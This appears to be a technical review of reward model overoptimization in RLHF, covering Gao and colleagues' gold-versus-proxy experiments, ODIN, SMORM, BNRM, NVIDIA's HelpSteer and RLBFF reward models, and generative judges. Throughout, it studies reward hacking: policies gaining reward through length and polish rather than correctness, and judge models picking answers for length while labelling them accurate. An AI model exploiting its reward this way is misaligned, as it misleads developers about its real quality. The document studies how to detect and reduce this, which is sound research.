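Researchers often use a gold reward model in place of human judges because it can score thousands of answers as optimization proceeds. Those scores can show when a policy's answers began to get worse, which a single test score after training can't.

### Finding where the two scores part

Gao and colleagues set up the standard version of this experiment. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimized answers against a proxy and recorded both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

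A growing gap between the proxy and gold scores is less serious than a fall in the gold score, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word "overoptimization" only for the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and both vary equally. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, so the gold score still rises, but by only 1 point on average for every 2 points of proxy score. If the gold score falls, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being largest among the answers with the highest proxy scores.

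Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of optimization to study because it involves no training. The policy writes $n$ answers, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure of how far this moves the output from the original policy is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula follows from ranking every possible answer by reward, from $u = 0$ for the lowest to $u = 1$ for the highest. The ranks of ordinary answers spread evenly over this range, while the rank of the best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. For $n = 405$, $\log n$ is 6.00 and the fraction is almost 1, so the divergence is about 5. Reaching a divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 answers.

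In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. If a policy can give only two answers and they are equally likely, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, no matter how many samples are drawn. The formula is close to exact when the policy is very unlikely to write the same answer twice, as with long chat answers.

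Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling follows a simple curve. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$,

$$G(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly the improvement fades. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. In an invented example with $\alpha = 1$, a $\beta$ of 0.3 puts the peak at a divergence of 2.8, or about 44 answers. A $\beta$ of 0.2 puts it at 6.25, or about 1,400 answers. An experiment that stops at 405 answers would detect the fall in the first case and miss it in the second.

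Reinforcement learning follows a slightly different curve from best-of-n sampling and uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the two can't be compared at equal divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that larger proxy reward models and more training data raised the gold score. In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### ODIN removes length from the reward

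Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, separated quality from one feature of style, length. Their reward model has a quality head and a length head on the same hidden state, with scores $r_Q$ and $r_L$. Both heads learn from ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the sum of their scores. An additional loss keeps them apart:

$$|\rho(r_Q, \text{length})| - \rho(r_L, \text{length}).$$

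$\rho$ is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. Minimizing this loss makes the length head's score follow the number of tokens and makes the quality head's score uncorrelated with it. A further penalty pushes the two heads' weights towards right angles. ODIN then discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone. ODIN removes length during training, when the whole network can still adapt, whereas ArmoRM subtracts verbosity from trained heads.

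The change almost eliminated the overall link with length. On held-out data, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Accuracy in predicting people's preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the results look less complete when divided by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer |
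|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN's quality head | 82.4% | 45.4% |

People preferred the longer answer in 66% of these pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, so even ODIN did so more often than people preferred it. One likely reason is that the correlation between reward and length is calculated across answers to different prompts, so it can be zero overall even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt tends to get the higher reward.

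The ODIN paper judged its trained policies with GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model. Because GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, the paper compared policies with similar average answer lengths. When answers averaged 210 tokens or more, policies trained with ODIN beat those trained with the ordinary reward, even when the ordinary runs had a length penalty and more tuning. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies' answers. The students' instructions mentioned the user's intent, clarity, directness and brevity, but had no separate criterion for factual accuracy.

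On TruthfulQA, the ODIN policies scored 34.6% to 34.7%, compared with 33.7% to 33.9% for policies trained with the ordinary reward. A difference of less than one point on 817 questions is too small to show that removing length from the reward made the policies more truthful.

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) had less success with a length correction in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They studied DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The correction changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

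### SMORM trains scalar and attribute heads together

Length is only one of the ratings in HelpSteer2. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) tests whether the full set of attribute ratings makes a reward model harder to exploit. The model it introduces is SMORM, short for joint single and multi-objective reward model. SMORM has a scalar head with weights $w_S$ and attribute heads with weights $w_k$, all reading the same hidden state $h$. Its loss is

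$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(w_S\cdot(h_w - h_l)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (w_k\cdot h - r_k)^2\Big].$$

The left term is the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of a preferred answer (hidden state $h_w$) and a rejected one ($h_l$). The right term is the regression loss on human ratings $r_k$. Both terms train the backbone, so the ratings affect the scalar score even though the two kinds of head have separate weights. The comparisons and ratings can come from different answers.

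After training, developers can use the scalar head alone, the average of the attribute heads, or the average of both kinds of score. The attribute average is a plain mean, so verbosity and complexity count as much as correctness. If correctness falls by 2 points while verbosity and complexity each rise by 1.5, the mean of the five ratings rises by 0.2. The team reasoned that a policy would have to do well on every attribute at once, which should make it harder to score highly with a poor answer.

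The main SMORM runs used a reward model trained on comparisons from Skywork80K, a set of about 80,000 pairs, and ratings from HelpSteer2. Only HelpSteer2 answers that were also in Skywork80K were kept, so the ratings added new labels but no new text. These runs are called out-of-distribution because the optimization prompts came from Unified-Feedback, a different kind of data from what the reward model was trained on. For the in-distribution runs, the comparisons also came from Unified-Feedback.

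Every run used Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, as the policy. The reward models used either Gemma-2B or the larger Mistral-7B as their backbone. PPO training made one pass through 20,000 prompts without a KL penalty. Best-of-n sampling used 1,000 other prompts, with up to 405 answers to each. The gold reward model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on all of Unified-Feedback.

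### How the reward models compared

The team compared SMORM with an ordinary scalar model, a pair of separately trained scalar and attribute models whose scores they combined, and ODIN. They also included GRM, from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024). GRM is a scalar model that is still trained to generate text while it learns to score answers, which helps preserve what its backbone learned before.

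With Gemma-2B as the backbone, the gold scores changed as follows:

| Reward model | PPO, out of distribution | Best-of-n, out of distribution | PPO, in distribution | Best-of-n, in distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Below SMORM | Above the separate models, below SMORM | Rose slowly, then fell | Fell |
| GRM | Rose | Fell | Rose quickly, then fell | Rose slowly, then levelled off |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose slightly | – | – |
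| Separate scalar and attribute models | Rose steadily | Rose, but below the scalar model | – | – |
| SMORM | Highest | Highest | Rose throughout | Rose throughout |

The separately trained models are the closest to what advocates of attribute scores propose, since their reward includes the predicted ratings. They did better than GRM and ODIN in both out-of-distribution tests, but in best-of-n sampling they chose worse answers than the scalar model alone. The team blames the weakness of the attribute model, which was trained on much less data.

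With Mistral-7B as the backbone, neither the scalar model nor GRM showed clear overoptimization out of distribution. The stronger backbone had evidently removed that problem without any attribute ratings, but SMORM still reached higher gold scores.

The developers also had GPT-4o compare answers from the trained policies on 500 prompts. In one set of runs, it preferred the SMORM policy to the scalar policy 75.7% of the time and to the GRM policy 69.5% of the time. The developers instructed GPT-4o to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail, and mentioned accuracy only in a longer list of factors to consider. A policy that wrote more detailed answers could therefore win more often without being more accurate.

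### Comparisons improved the correctness head

Joint training helped the attribute heads at least as much as the scalar head. The table compares models trained only on attribute ratings with the average of SMORM's attribute heads:

| Backbone and data | RewardBench, ratings only | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, ratings only | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, HelpSteer2 and 40,000 comparisons | 55.8 | 65.4 | 51.8 | 54.1 |
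| Gemma-2B, UltraFeedback and 400,000 comparisons | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B, HelpSteer2 and 40,000 comparisons | 66.0 | 79.9 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback and 400,000 comparisons | 76.3 | 80.7 | 57.2 | 62.6 |

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model chooses the right answer when style and correctness vary separately. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2's human ratings scored 52.0, barely above the 50 expected from guessing. Adding comparisons to the training data raised the score to 64.4.

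The joint models had more data, which could explain some of the gain. In a smaller test with a Llama model, the team built the comparisons from HelpSteer2's own ratings, so joint training added no new judgements. The RM-Bench score still rose from 49.2 to 53.0. The Bradley–Terry loss therefore seems to help the attribute heads learn even without new judgements, although a gain of 3.8 points from near chance is modest.

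The SMORM paper also measured how much higher each head scored the right answer than the wrong one. When the two answers had the same style, the average gap on correctness was 0.00 for the model trained only on ratings and 0.43 for the joint model, with a variance of 0.68 for the joint model. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the joint model's correctness head scored the right answer higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the ratings-only model. These figures include the easier safety prompts.

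The correctness head improved because it shared a backbone with a model of overall preferences. Attribute ratings were supposed to provide information that overall preferences lack, but here the head learned very little from the ratings alone about which answers were right.

The name of a head can also be a poor guide to what it measures. Taken at face value, the joint model's verbosity head rated more elaborate answers as less verbose. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, it rated the right answer 0.33 higher on average. In the easy comparisons, where the right answer is more elaborate, it rated the right answer 0.30 lower.

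### What SMORM's theorems guarantee

In the optimization runs, SMORM's scalar head did about as well by itself as it did when averaged with the attribute heads. The developers offer a theorem to explain why. If $r_s$ is the scalar score and $r_m$ is the average of the attribute scores, then for every answer

$$r_m \ge c\,r_s - \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They conclude that a high scalar score ensures a reasonable average across the attributes.

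The proof treats each head's weights as a vector in the space of hidden states. After rescaling this space, it splits each attribute's vector into components parallel and orthogonal to the scalar head's vector. The parallel component's contribution changes in step with the scalar score, which gives $c$. The orthogonal component can lower the attribute average while the scalar score stays the same, but the bounded size of the hidden states limits this drop, which gives $\varepsilon$. The proof also requires the attributes together to correlate positively with people's preferences.

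This guarantee applies only to the average, so correctness can still fall. Suppose that, through the aligned parts, each extra point of scalar score adds 0.3 to helpfulness, 0.2 to coherence, 0.4 to complexity and 0.6 to verbosity, and subtracts 0.5 from correctness. The five changes add up to 1, so $c$ is 0.2 and the theorem's condition holds. The theorem allows this pattern, though it would be surprising in HelpSteer2, where correctness and helpfulness nearly coincide.

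The size of $\varepsilon$ matters just as much, because any two linear heads satisfy an inequality of this form if hidden states are bounded and $\varepsilon$ is large enough. For example, a lower bound of −1 is uninformative if the attribute average always lies between 0 and 4. The developers don't estimate $\varepsilon$ for their trained models, so the theorem can't show that their scalar head enforces any particular level of quality. Even a tight bound would apply only to the predicted ratings, which can be wrong.

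By another theorem, joint training lowers the expected squared error of both kinds of head. Every extra label carries some information about the shared backbone, which allows a more precise estimate of its parameters. The argument assumes that each label equals the true score plus random noise that averages to zero. Raters who consistently miss errors in assertive answers violate this assumption, and collecting more of their ratings would not correct the bias.

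When the policy trained on the scalar head alone, its reward had no separate correctness term, and a developer could have deleted the attribute heads before optimization began. The benefit must have come from how the ratings changed the shared representation. This supports collecting attribute ratings, but not the claim that a separate correctness score protects accuracy while a policy trains. The team didn't try leaving out the correctness ratings, so we can't tell whether they contributed more than the ratings for the other four attributes.

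### A gold model can share the proxy's taste for style

A gold reward model can reveal an error only if it penalizes the error. Suppose both the proxy and the gold model score the polished, wrong pasta answer above the plain, correct one. As best-of-n sampling selects more answers like it, both scores will rise and their curves won't diverge. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that policies and evaluators can converge on shared blind spots during training. Two reward models can also start with the same blind spots if they are trained on similar preferences.

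SMORM's gold model may have this bias. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary scalar Gemma-2B model on 40,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, the source of the gold model's training data. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, its scores correlated with length at 0.49, and it preferred the right answer only 33.6% of the time. The gold model is larger and was trained on the whole dataset, so it may be less biased, but the SMORM paper doesn't report its accuracy on these comparisons.

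In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model had labelled the proxy's training data, so any disagreement was an error by the proxy. That isn't true of SMORM's out-of-distribution runs. Even a proxy that had learned Skywork80K's preferences perfectly would get lower gold scores wherever Unified-Feedback's preferences differed. Some of the apparent failures of ODIN and GRM could therefore reflect differences between the datasets.

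SMORM's developers tracked correctness during PPO using SMORM's own attribute heads. When they trained the policy with the ordinary scalar reward model, its ratings rose for complexity and verbosity but fell for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. When they used SMORM's scalar head instead, all five ratings rose.

The fall under the ordinary reward is useful evidence because that policy had not been optimized against SMORM. It is consistent with the concern that a scalar reward encourages style over accuracy. The rise under SMORM is much weaker evidence because the attribute heads share a representation with the head that supplied the reward, so an error in that representation could raise both scores.

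### Similar results without attribute ratings

No independent replication of SMORM's runs seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later test is the work by Duan and colleagues, who used the same small backbone and the same comparison data but no attribute ratings. Their reward model, BNRM, calculates a score as

$$r = \sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ measures how strongly an answer shows feature $k$ and $\Phi_k$ is that feature's weight for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero, so features that don't consistently help to predict preferences tend to lose their weight. The model finds the features itself, and nobody labels one "correctness" in advance.

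The two teams report accuracy on several of the same tests, for models trained on 40,000 comparisons:

| Gemma-2B reward model | Attribute ratings used | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scalar | None | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | about 64 |
| SMORM, scalar head | HelpSteer2 | 72.9 | 77.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| BNRM | None | 74.2 | 83.6 | 75.2 | 72.5 |

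BNRM scored higher than SMORM on all four tests. This shows that a reward model can make gains of this size without ratings, but it doesn't establish that BNRM is the better design, because the training details may differ. In best-of-n sampling with an ordinary scalar proxy, the gold score fell as KL divergence increased, while BNRM's proxy score stayed in line with the gold score.

BNRM's results on RM-Bench also show that a proxy can stay in line with a gold reward model and still often prefer wrong answers. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, the correlation between BNRM's scores and length was only 0.12. Yet its reported averages imply that it preferred the right answer in only about 36% of those comparisons, against 33.6% for the scalar model. When style was equal, accuracy was 62.1% for BNRM and 61.7% for the scalar model.

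Duan and colleagues recognized that agreement with another reward model was not enough, so they had two experts with PhDs compare 50 pairs of answers. The experts preferred a policy trained with BNRM in 51% of comparisons and the chat model it started from in 31%. This is better evidence of quality than a gold score, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of BNRM because the experts didn't compare this policy with one trained using an ordinary reward model.

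Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, also improved a scalar reward model. They trained a decoder to reconstruct a prompt from an answer, reasoning that what different answers to the same prompt have in common is mostly what the user asked for. They then used the reconstruction error as an extra signal in training the reward model. Best-of-n sampling with this model selected shorter answers that won more often in comparisons adjusted for length.

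The decoder picked a good answer over a version rewritten in a different style up to 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at picking the answer people preferred over the one they rejected. The signal measures whether an answer addresses the prompt, and a wrong answer about cooking pasta in Denver can address it as well as a right one.

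## Evidence from later systems: what developers kept, dropped and replaced

Developers' later design choices are also evidence. NVIDIA is the most useful company to follow because it commissioned the HelpSteer ratings, trained attribute reward models on them, and then published the systems that replaced those models.

### Nemotron's weights penalize verbosity

The model card for NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* recommends these weights to anyone who wants a single score:

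$$R = 0.3\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.74\,\text{correctness} + 0.46\,\text{coherence} + 0.47\,\text{complexity} - 0.33\,\text{verbosity}.$$

Correctness has the largest weight, as it does in the HelpSteer2 goodness score. Unlike that score, this one also counts complexity and verbosity, and an extra point of verbosity lowers an answer's score by 0.33.

A longer answer can easily escape the penalty if the added length also makes it look more sophisticated. One more point each of verbosity and complexity raises the reward by 0.14. If the extra detail also leads the correctness head to score the answer one point higher, the total gain is 0.88. A real loss of one point of correctness lowers the reward by 0.74, which one more point each of helpfulness and complexity (0.77) would offset.

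The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) argues that predicting several attributes separates real helpfulness from irrelevant features, such as length, better than ranking pairs of answers does. It supports the design with RewardBench scores, which don't isolate the effect of length. On RM-Bench, which varies style separately, the same reward model did slightly worse than chance in chat, maths and code when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one.

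NVIDIA used this reward model to prepare training data for its own chatbot, filtering synthetic conversations and choosing the better answer in each pair. It trained the chatbot first on which answer won, and later also on the size of the gap in total reward. In both cases, NVIDIA combined the five ratings into one number before the chatbot learned from them.

### Replacing five ratings with one

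By October 2024, NVIDIA had moved to a scalar reward model. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict only helpfulness ratings, trained it further on comparisons of the same answers, and then multiplied the change in weights from this second step by 1.52. The model scored 93.0 on RewardBench after the first step, 93.7 after the second and 94.1 after the third.

The developers started from helpfulness alone because a single rating avoids conflicts between attributes and needs no weights. They also did so because the five-attribute model had scored slightly lower on RewardBench, at 92.4, even though its weights were chosen using that same benchmark. To find those weights, the team searched values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each attribute, which gives about four million combinations.

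The new reward model needed 24 node-hours of training on ratings and another 8 on comparisons, so saving compute was not the motive. The team acknowledged that the new model's scores, which ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, aren't comparable across prompts. Developers therefore can't use them to discard every answer below a fixed score, as they can with attribute ratings. For this reason, the team recommended rating-based models for filtering data and comparison-based ones for reinforcement learning.

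Correctness didn't disappear from the process. It moved into the instructions for annotators, who had to put following instructions first, correctness second, formatting third and clarity fourth. They also recorded how strongly they preferred an answer, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better), and the loss used this strength $m$ as a multiplier:

$$L = -m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

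Under the guidelines, a right answer is "much better" than a wrong one, while a small difference in formatting makes an answer only "slightly better". The loss is 6.38 if the reward model scores the wrong pasta answer 2 points above the right one, and 2.13 if it makes the same mistake on a pair that differs slightly in formatting. But annotators could also choose "much better" for a major difference in readability or formatting, so a strong preference doesn't always mean the worse answer contains an error.

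The annotators explained their choices in writing, and a language model classified the explanations. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, persuasiveness and authority. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the guidelines had kept attention on substance. But good structure and conciseness were counted in a different category, which 90.1% of explanations mentioned. People who miss an error because the text sounds confident are also unlikely to give that confidence as their reason.

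### Longer answers from the scalar reward

The team then trained Llama 3.1 70B with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training compared each answer's reward with the average of the other three. The table also includes two runs with PPO, one of which used NVIDIA's older attribute reward model:

| Policy | Average length (characters) | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT Bench |
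|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,729 | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| REINFORCE, scalar reward | 2,200 | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 |
| PPO, scalar reward | 1,843 | 58.6 | 43.8 | 8.74 |
| PPO, older attribute reward | 1,506 | 49.3 | 38.2 | 8.71 |

Answers became 27% longer under REINFORCE. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra text was meaningful, since the AlpacaEval score adjusts for length and still rose sharply. One of their examples supports this. When asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", the original policy answered two, while the REINFORCE policy listed the letters one by one, which made its answer longer and led it to the correct count of three.

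Scores on tests with exact answers changed much less. The policy went from 82.2% to 82.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 91.6% to 90.9% on school maths, and from 80.5% to 83.5% on short programming problems. REINFORCE evidently did little harm to these abilities, but the 29-point gain on Arena Hard, which GPT-4 judges, mostly reflects something other than better knowledge, possibly clearer explanation, closer attention to the request, or a style that GPT-4 scores highly.

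The two PPO runs are the closest NVIDIA came to testing an attribute reward against a scalar one on a policy. Both started from the same policy, and answers got shorter with the attribute reward and longer with the scalar one. The scalar reward also led to better scores from the AI judges. But the reward models differed in their base model and training data as well as their design, and only the scalar run had a second round of PPO. The team doesn't report factual accuracy for either run.

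NVIDIA's switch is therefore good evidence about convenience and benchmark accuracy. A team that had already paid for correctness ratings found that it could build a stronger reward model without predicting them. The team never removed the correctness score while keeping everything else the same, so the switch doesn't show much about whether that score protects accuracy during training. NVIDIA has since marked its hosted copy of the 340B attribute model as deprecated, but this isn't strong evidence either, since companies retire old models for many reasons.

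### HelpSteer3 collects preferences and written feedback

NVIDIA's next dataset, HelpSteer3, has no public five-attribute ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a part of the dataset in which annotators compared two answers on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. This part covers 40,476 pairs in general chat, science and maths, code, and 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, and code annotators needed software engineering experience. Annotators could search the internet to check facts but could not use language models.

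An overall preference mixes correctness with style even when it comes from expert annotators, who should catch more errors. NVIDIA asked the annotators comparing code to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked, since real programmers care about both. A reward model trained only on these comparisons chose the correct program in 65.5% of RM-Bench's code comparisons, against 68.5% for one trained only on the science and maths comparisons. On the coding questions in JudgeBench, a benchmark of right and wrong answers to difficult problems, the two models scored 54.8% and 66.7% respectively. Wang and colleagues suggest that the code data could complement other datasets that focus on correctness.

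The choice of data also changed how much length mattered. A reward model trained on the English comparisons scored a concise right answer above a concise wrong one 84.6% of the time, but above a longer wrong one only 59.8% of the time. For a reward model trained only on the comparisons in other languages, accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both were scalar models with the same base and loss, so a developer can greatly reduce length bias by changing the data, without adding attribute heads.

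Yet AI judges scored the policy trained with the more biased reward model higher. Llama 3.3 70B scored 87.0 on Arena Hard after training with the English reward model, compared with 69.8 with the multilingual one. The English data may have suited those prompts better, or the judges may also give higher scores to longer answers. A developer who chooses a reward model by such scores could choose the one with the stronger style bias.

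### RLBFF turns feedback into yes-or-no questions

A few months later, *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) brought back separate judgements in another form. Reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, as the name stands for, replaces the five fixed ratings with questions about whether an answer satisfies a particular principle, such as accuracy of information or clarity. The paper used HelpSteer3's written feedback, in which up to three people had each described an answer's strengths and weaknesses in 50 to 250 words.

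The language model DeepSeek V3 read each piece of feedback, listed the principles it mentioned, quoted the supporting passage, and marked each principle as satisfied, not satisfied or partly satisfied. The team dropped the partial cases because "partly" could mean anything from 10% to 90%. It also dropped "helpfulness" because that describes overall quality. The team kept a principle only if every other annotator of the same answer had mentioned a similar one, which reduced 1.2 million extracted principles to about 100,000. This filter removes many eccentric opinions, but if only one annotator comments on accuracy, it removes that comment too. Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted judgements, and the majority agreed with 88.9% of them.

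The team then trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer Yes or No, given a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a principle $p$. The reward is the difference between two log probabilities:

$$R = \log P(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,p) - \log P(\text{No}\mid x,y,p).$$

If the model gives Yes a probability of 90% and No 10%, the reward is 2.2. Attribute heads all use the same hidden state, whichever rating a developer wants. This model takes the principle as part of its input, so the whole network can process the answer differently when the question is about accuracy.

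The comparison below holds the prompts and answers constant, though the labels differ:

| Reward model | RM-Bench easy | RM-Bench normal | RM-Bench hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, trained on preferences | 89.2 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 68.9 |
| Trained only on whether the answer is helpful | 85.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| Trained on many principles, tested with "accuracy of information" | 85.3 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 70.9 |
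| Trained on many principles, tested with a principle suited to each category | 85.5 | 84.9 | 80.5 | 76.3 |

Asking only about accuracy gave much better results on hard comparisons than using the scalar model or asking about helpfulness. This is some of the best evidence that judging correctness separately makes a reward model less sensitive to style. Normal accuracy rose by only 2.3 points over the scalar model, so most of the benefit again came from lower sensitivity to style rather than from recognizing more errors. The last row has an additional advantage because the researchers told the model which quality to look for in each test category.

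Two other results weaken the case for asking about accuracy separately. The scalar model trained on HelpSteer3's multilingual comparisons averaged 82.4 on RM-Bench, slightly above the 81.9 for the accuracy question. On PrincipleBench, a new benchmark that Wang and colleagues built from unpublished human labels, the scalar model chose the answer without incorrect information 91.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% for the model asked directly about accuracy. The percentages fit a set of 94 pairs, which would make the gap only two pairs. On this test, a general preference score detected inaccuracy about as well as a direct question did.

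The annotators who produced these labels marked incorrect and missing information as separate faults, as HelpSteer2's raters did. NVIDIA used the labels to test reward models, not to train them.

To train Qwen3-32B, the team switched to a version of the reward model that reasons in writing before it answers Yes or No. Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 using the scalar reward. On WildBench, a set of real user requests, its score rose from 67.6 to 70.3, compared with 67.4 using the scalar reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because only one of the two rewards reasons at length. Language models also judged both benchmarks, so the scores don't show whether Qwen3-32B made fewer factual errors.

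Each answer's reward also depended on a single principle, which the policy could not see. If the principle was clarity, a clear but wrong answer could score well. Correctness influenced training only through prompts whose principles concerned it, although "accuracy" was among the most common words in the principles. HelpSteer2's weighted sum, despite its faults, lowered the reward for any answer with predicted errors.

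### Naming the criteria is not enough

A generative reward model writes out its evaluation before giving a verdict. Many list criteria, compare two answers on each one, and then pick a winner. A developer can read the judgment on accuracy separately from the judgment on clarity, much as with ratings from separate heads.

In the RLBFF tests, the generative versions, which write out their reasoning, took more than 10 seconds per task, while the scalar version took under 0.1. The generative version of RLBFF did better than the scalar one on RM-Bench and JudgeBench but worse on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models focus on correctness and neglect other qualities. But the generative version also scored lower on accuracy itself (84.0%, against 89.4% for the scalar version), which doesn't fit that explanation.

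Two papers from 2026 examined whether the written criteria actually support the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, first trained a model to imitate worked evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it whenever its final choice matched the human preference. On HelpSteer3, they compared its verdicts on individual criteria with the written human feedback:

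| Training | Final choice correct | Verdicts on individual criteria correct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the final choice only | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| Reward for both, with guidance on criteria | 76.7% | 65.8% |

When the model was rewarded only for its final choice, it picked the right winner more often, but its stated reasons got worse. It could choose an answer for its length, label it more accurate, and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained a second model to compare the answers on one criterion at a time, without seeing the final choice. They then based part of the main model's reward on agreement with these judgments. When they removed that part of the reward, accuracy on individual criteria fell to 56.5%.

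*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates correctness from style more directly. Its reward model lists the differences between two answers, labels each as material or immaterial, and turns only the material ones into criteria. Differences in facts, reasoning or compliance with the request are material, while length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them.

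Training on the final choice alone again raised the rate of correct choices made without the right evidence, from 11.5% to 21.6%, and lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. The full method multiplies the reward for the right choice by a score for how well the stated differences match reference evidence, so good reasons add no reward if the choice is wrong. This cut the rate to 5.1% and raised RM-Bench accuracy to 76.1%. Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them gave 10.2% and 74.0%, which agrees with the theoretical case for gates over sums.

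The two papers share a lead author and sources of training data, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. Language models also prepared the reference evidence from human feedback. Still, both papers found the same failure, and it applies to attribute scores in general. If training rewards only the overall verdict, a component called "accuracy" can come to measure accuracy less well even as the verdict improves.

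Both teams also used several reward models to choose training pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The policy scored 51.3 on Arena Hard before this training. It scored 50.8 after training on pairs chosen by ArmoRM, 55.1 with a scalar Skywork model, and 56.4 to 56.6 with the new 8-billion-parameter generative models. ArmoRM's 19 named ratings gave no advantage over the Skywork model's single score in this test, but the reward models had different training data, and the test again relied on an AI judge.

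### Taking correctness from outside the reward model

Developers who can check an answer directly have less need for a learned correctness score. NVIDIA was already checking some answers directly in 2024, even though it had a correctness head available. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, the team compared answers to maths problems with the known solutions and used a Python program to check instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. It then built training pairs with the correct answer as the preferred response and the incorrect answer as the rejected one. The team used a learned judge only for prompts without an objective answer.

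For those prompts, NVIDIA first used a language model to compare the answers, then switched to its own reward model because it was more accurate. On RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, the reward model was right 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the language model. NVIDIA bypassed the reward model for maths, which suggests that the team trusted an answer key more than any predicted rating.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards extends the same idea. A checker gives the full reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Wang and colleagues note in *RLBFF* that recent open-weight chatbots combine these rewards with human feedback, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Human feedback applies to almost any request but can reward length or agreement with the user. A checker ignores style, but it applies to few tasks and can reject a right answer in an unexpected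 form, such as "180 minutes" when the answer key has "3 hours".

Researchers have tried to extend correctness checks to more kinds of tasks. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues found that rule-based checkers work on surprisingly few problems, even in structured subjects, and can perform worse as the training data becomes more varied. They instead use a language model as the verifier, and its reward can reflect uncertainty. *Rubrics as Rewards* covers medical and scientific questions that have no simple answer key, and scores each answer against criteria specific to the question. The 2025 factuality experiments searched the web for evidence supporting each claim and used a language model's comparison to judge relevance. All three approaches bring back a learned judge, which can make mistakes, but give it a narrower question than which answer is better.

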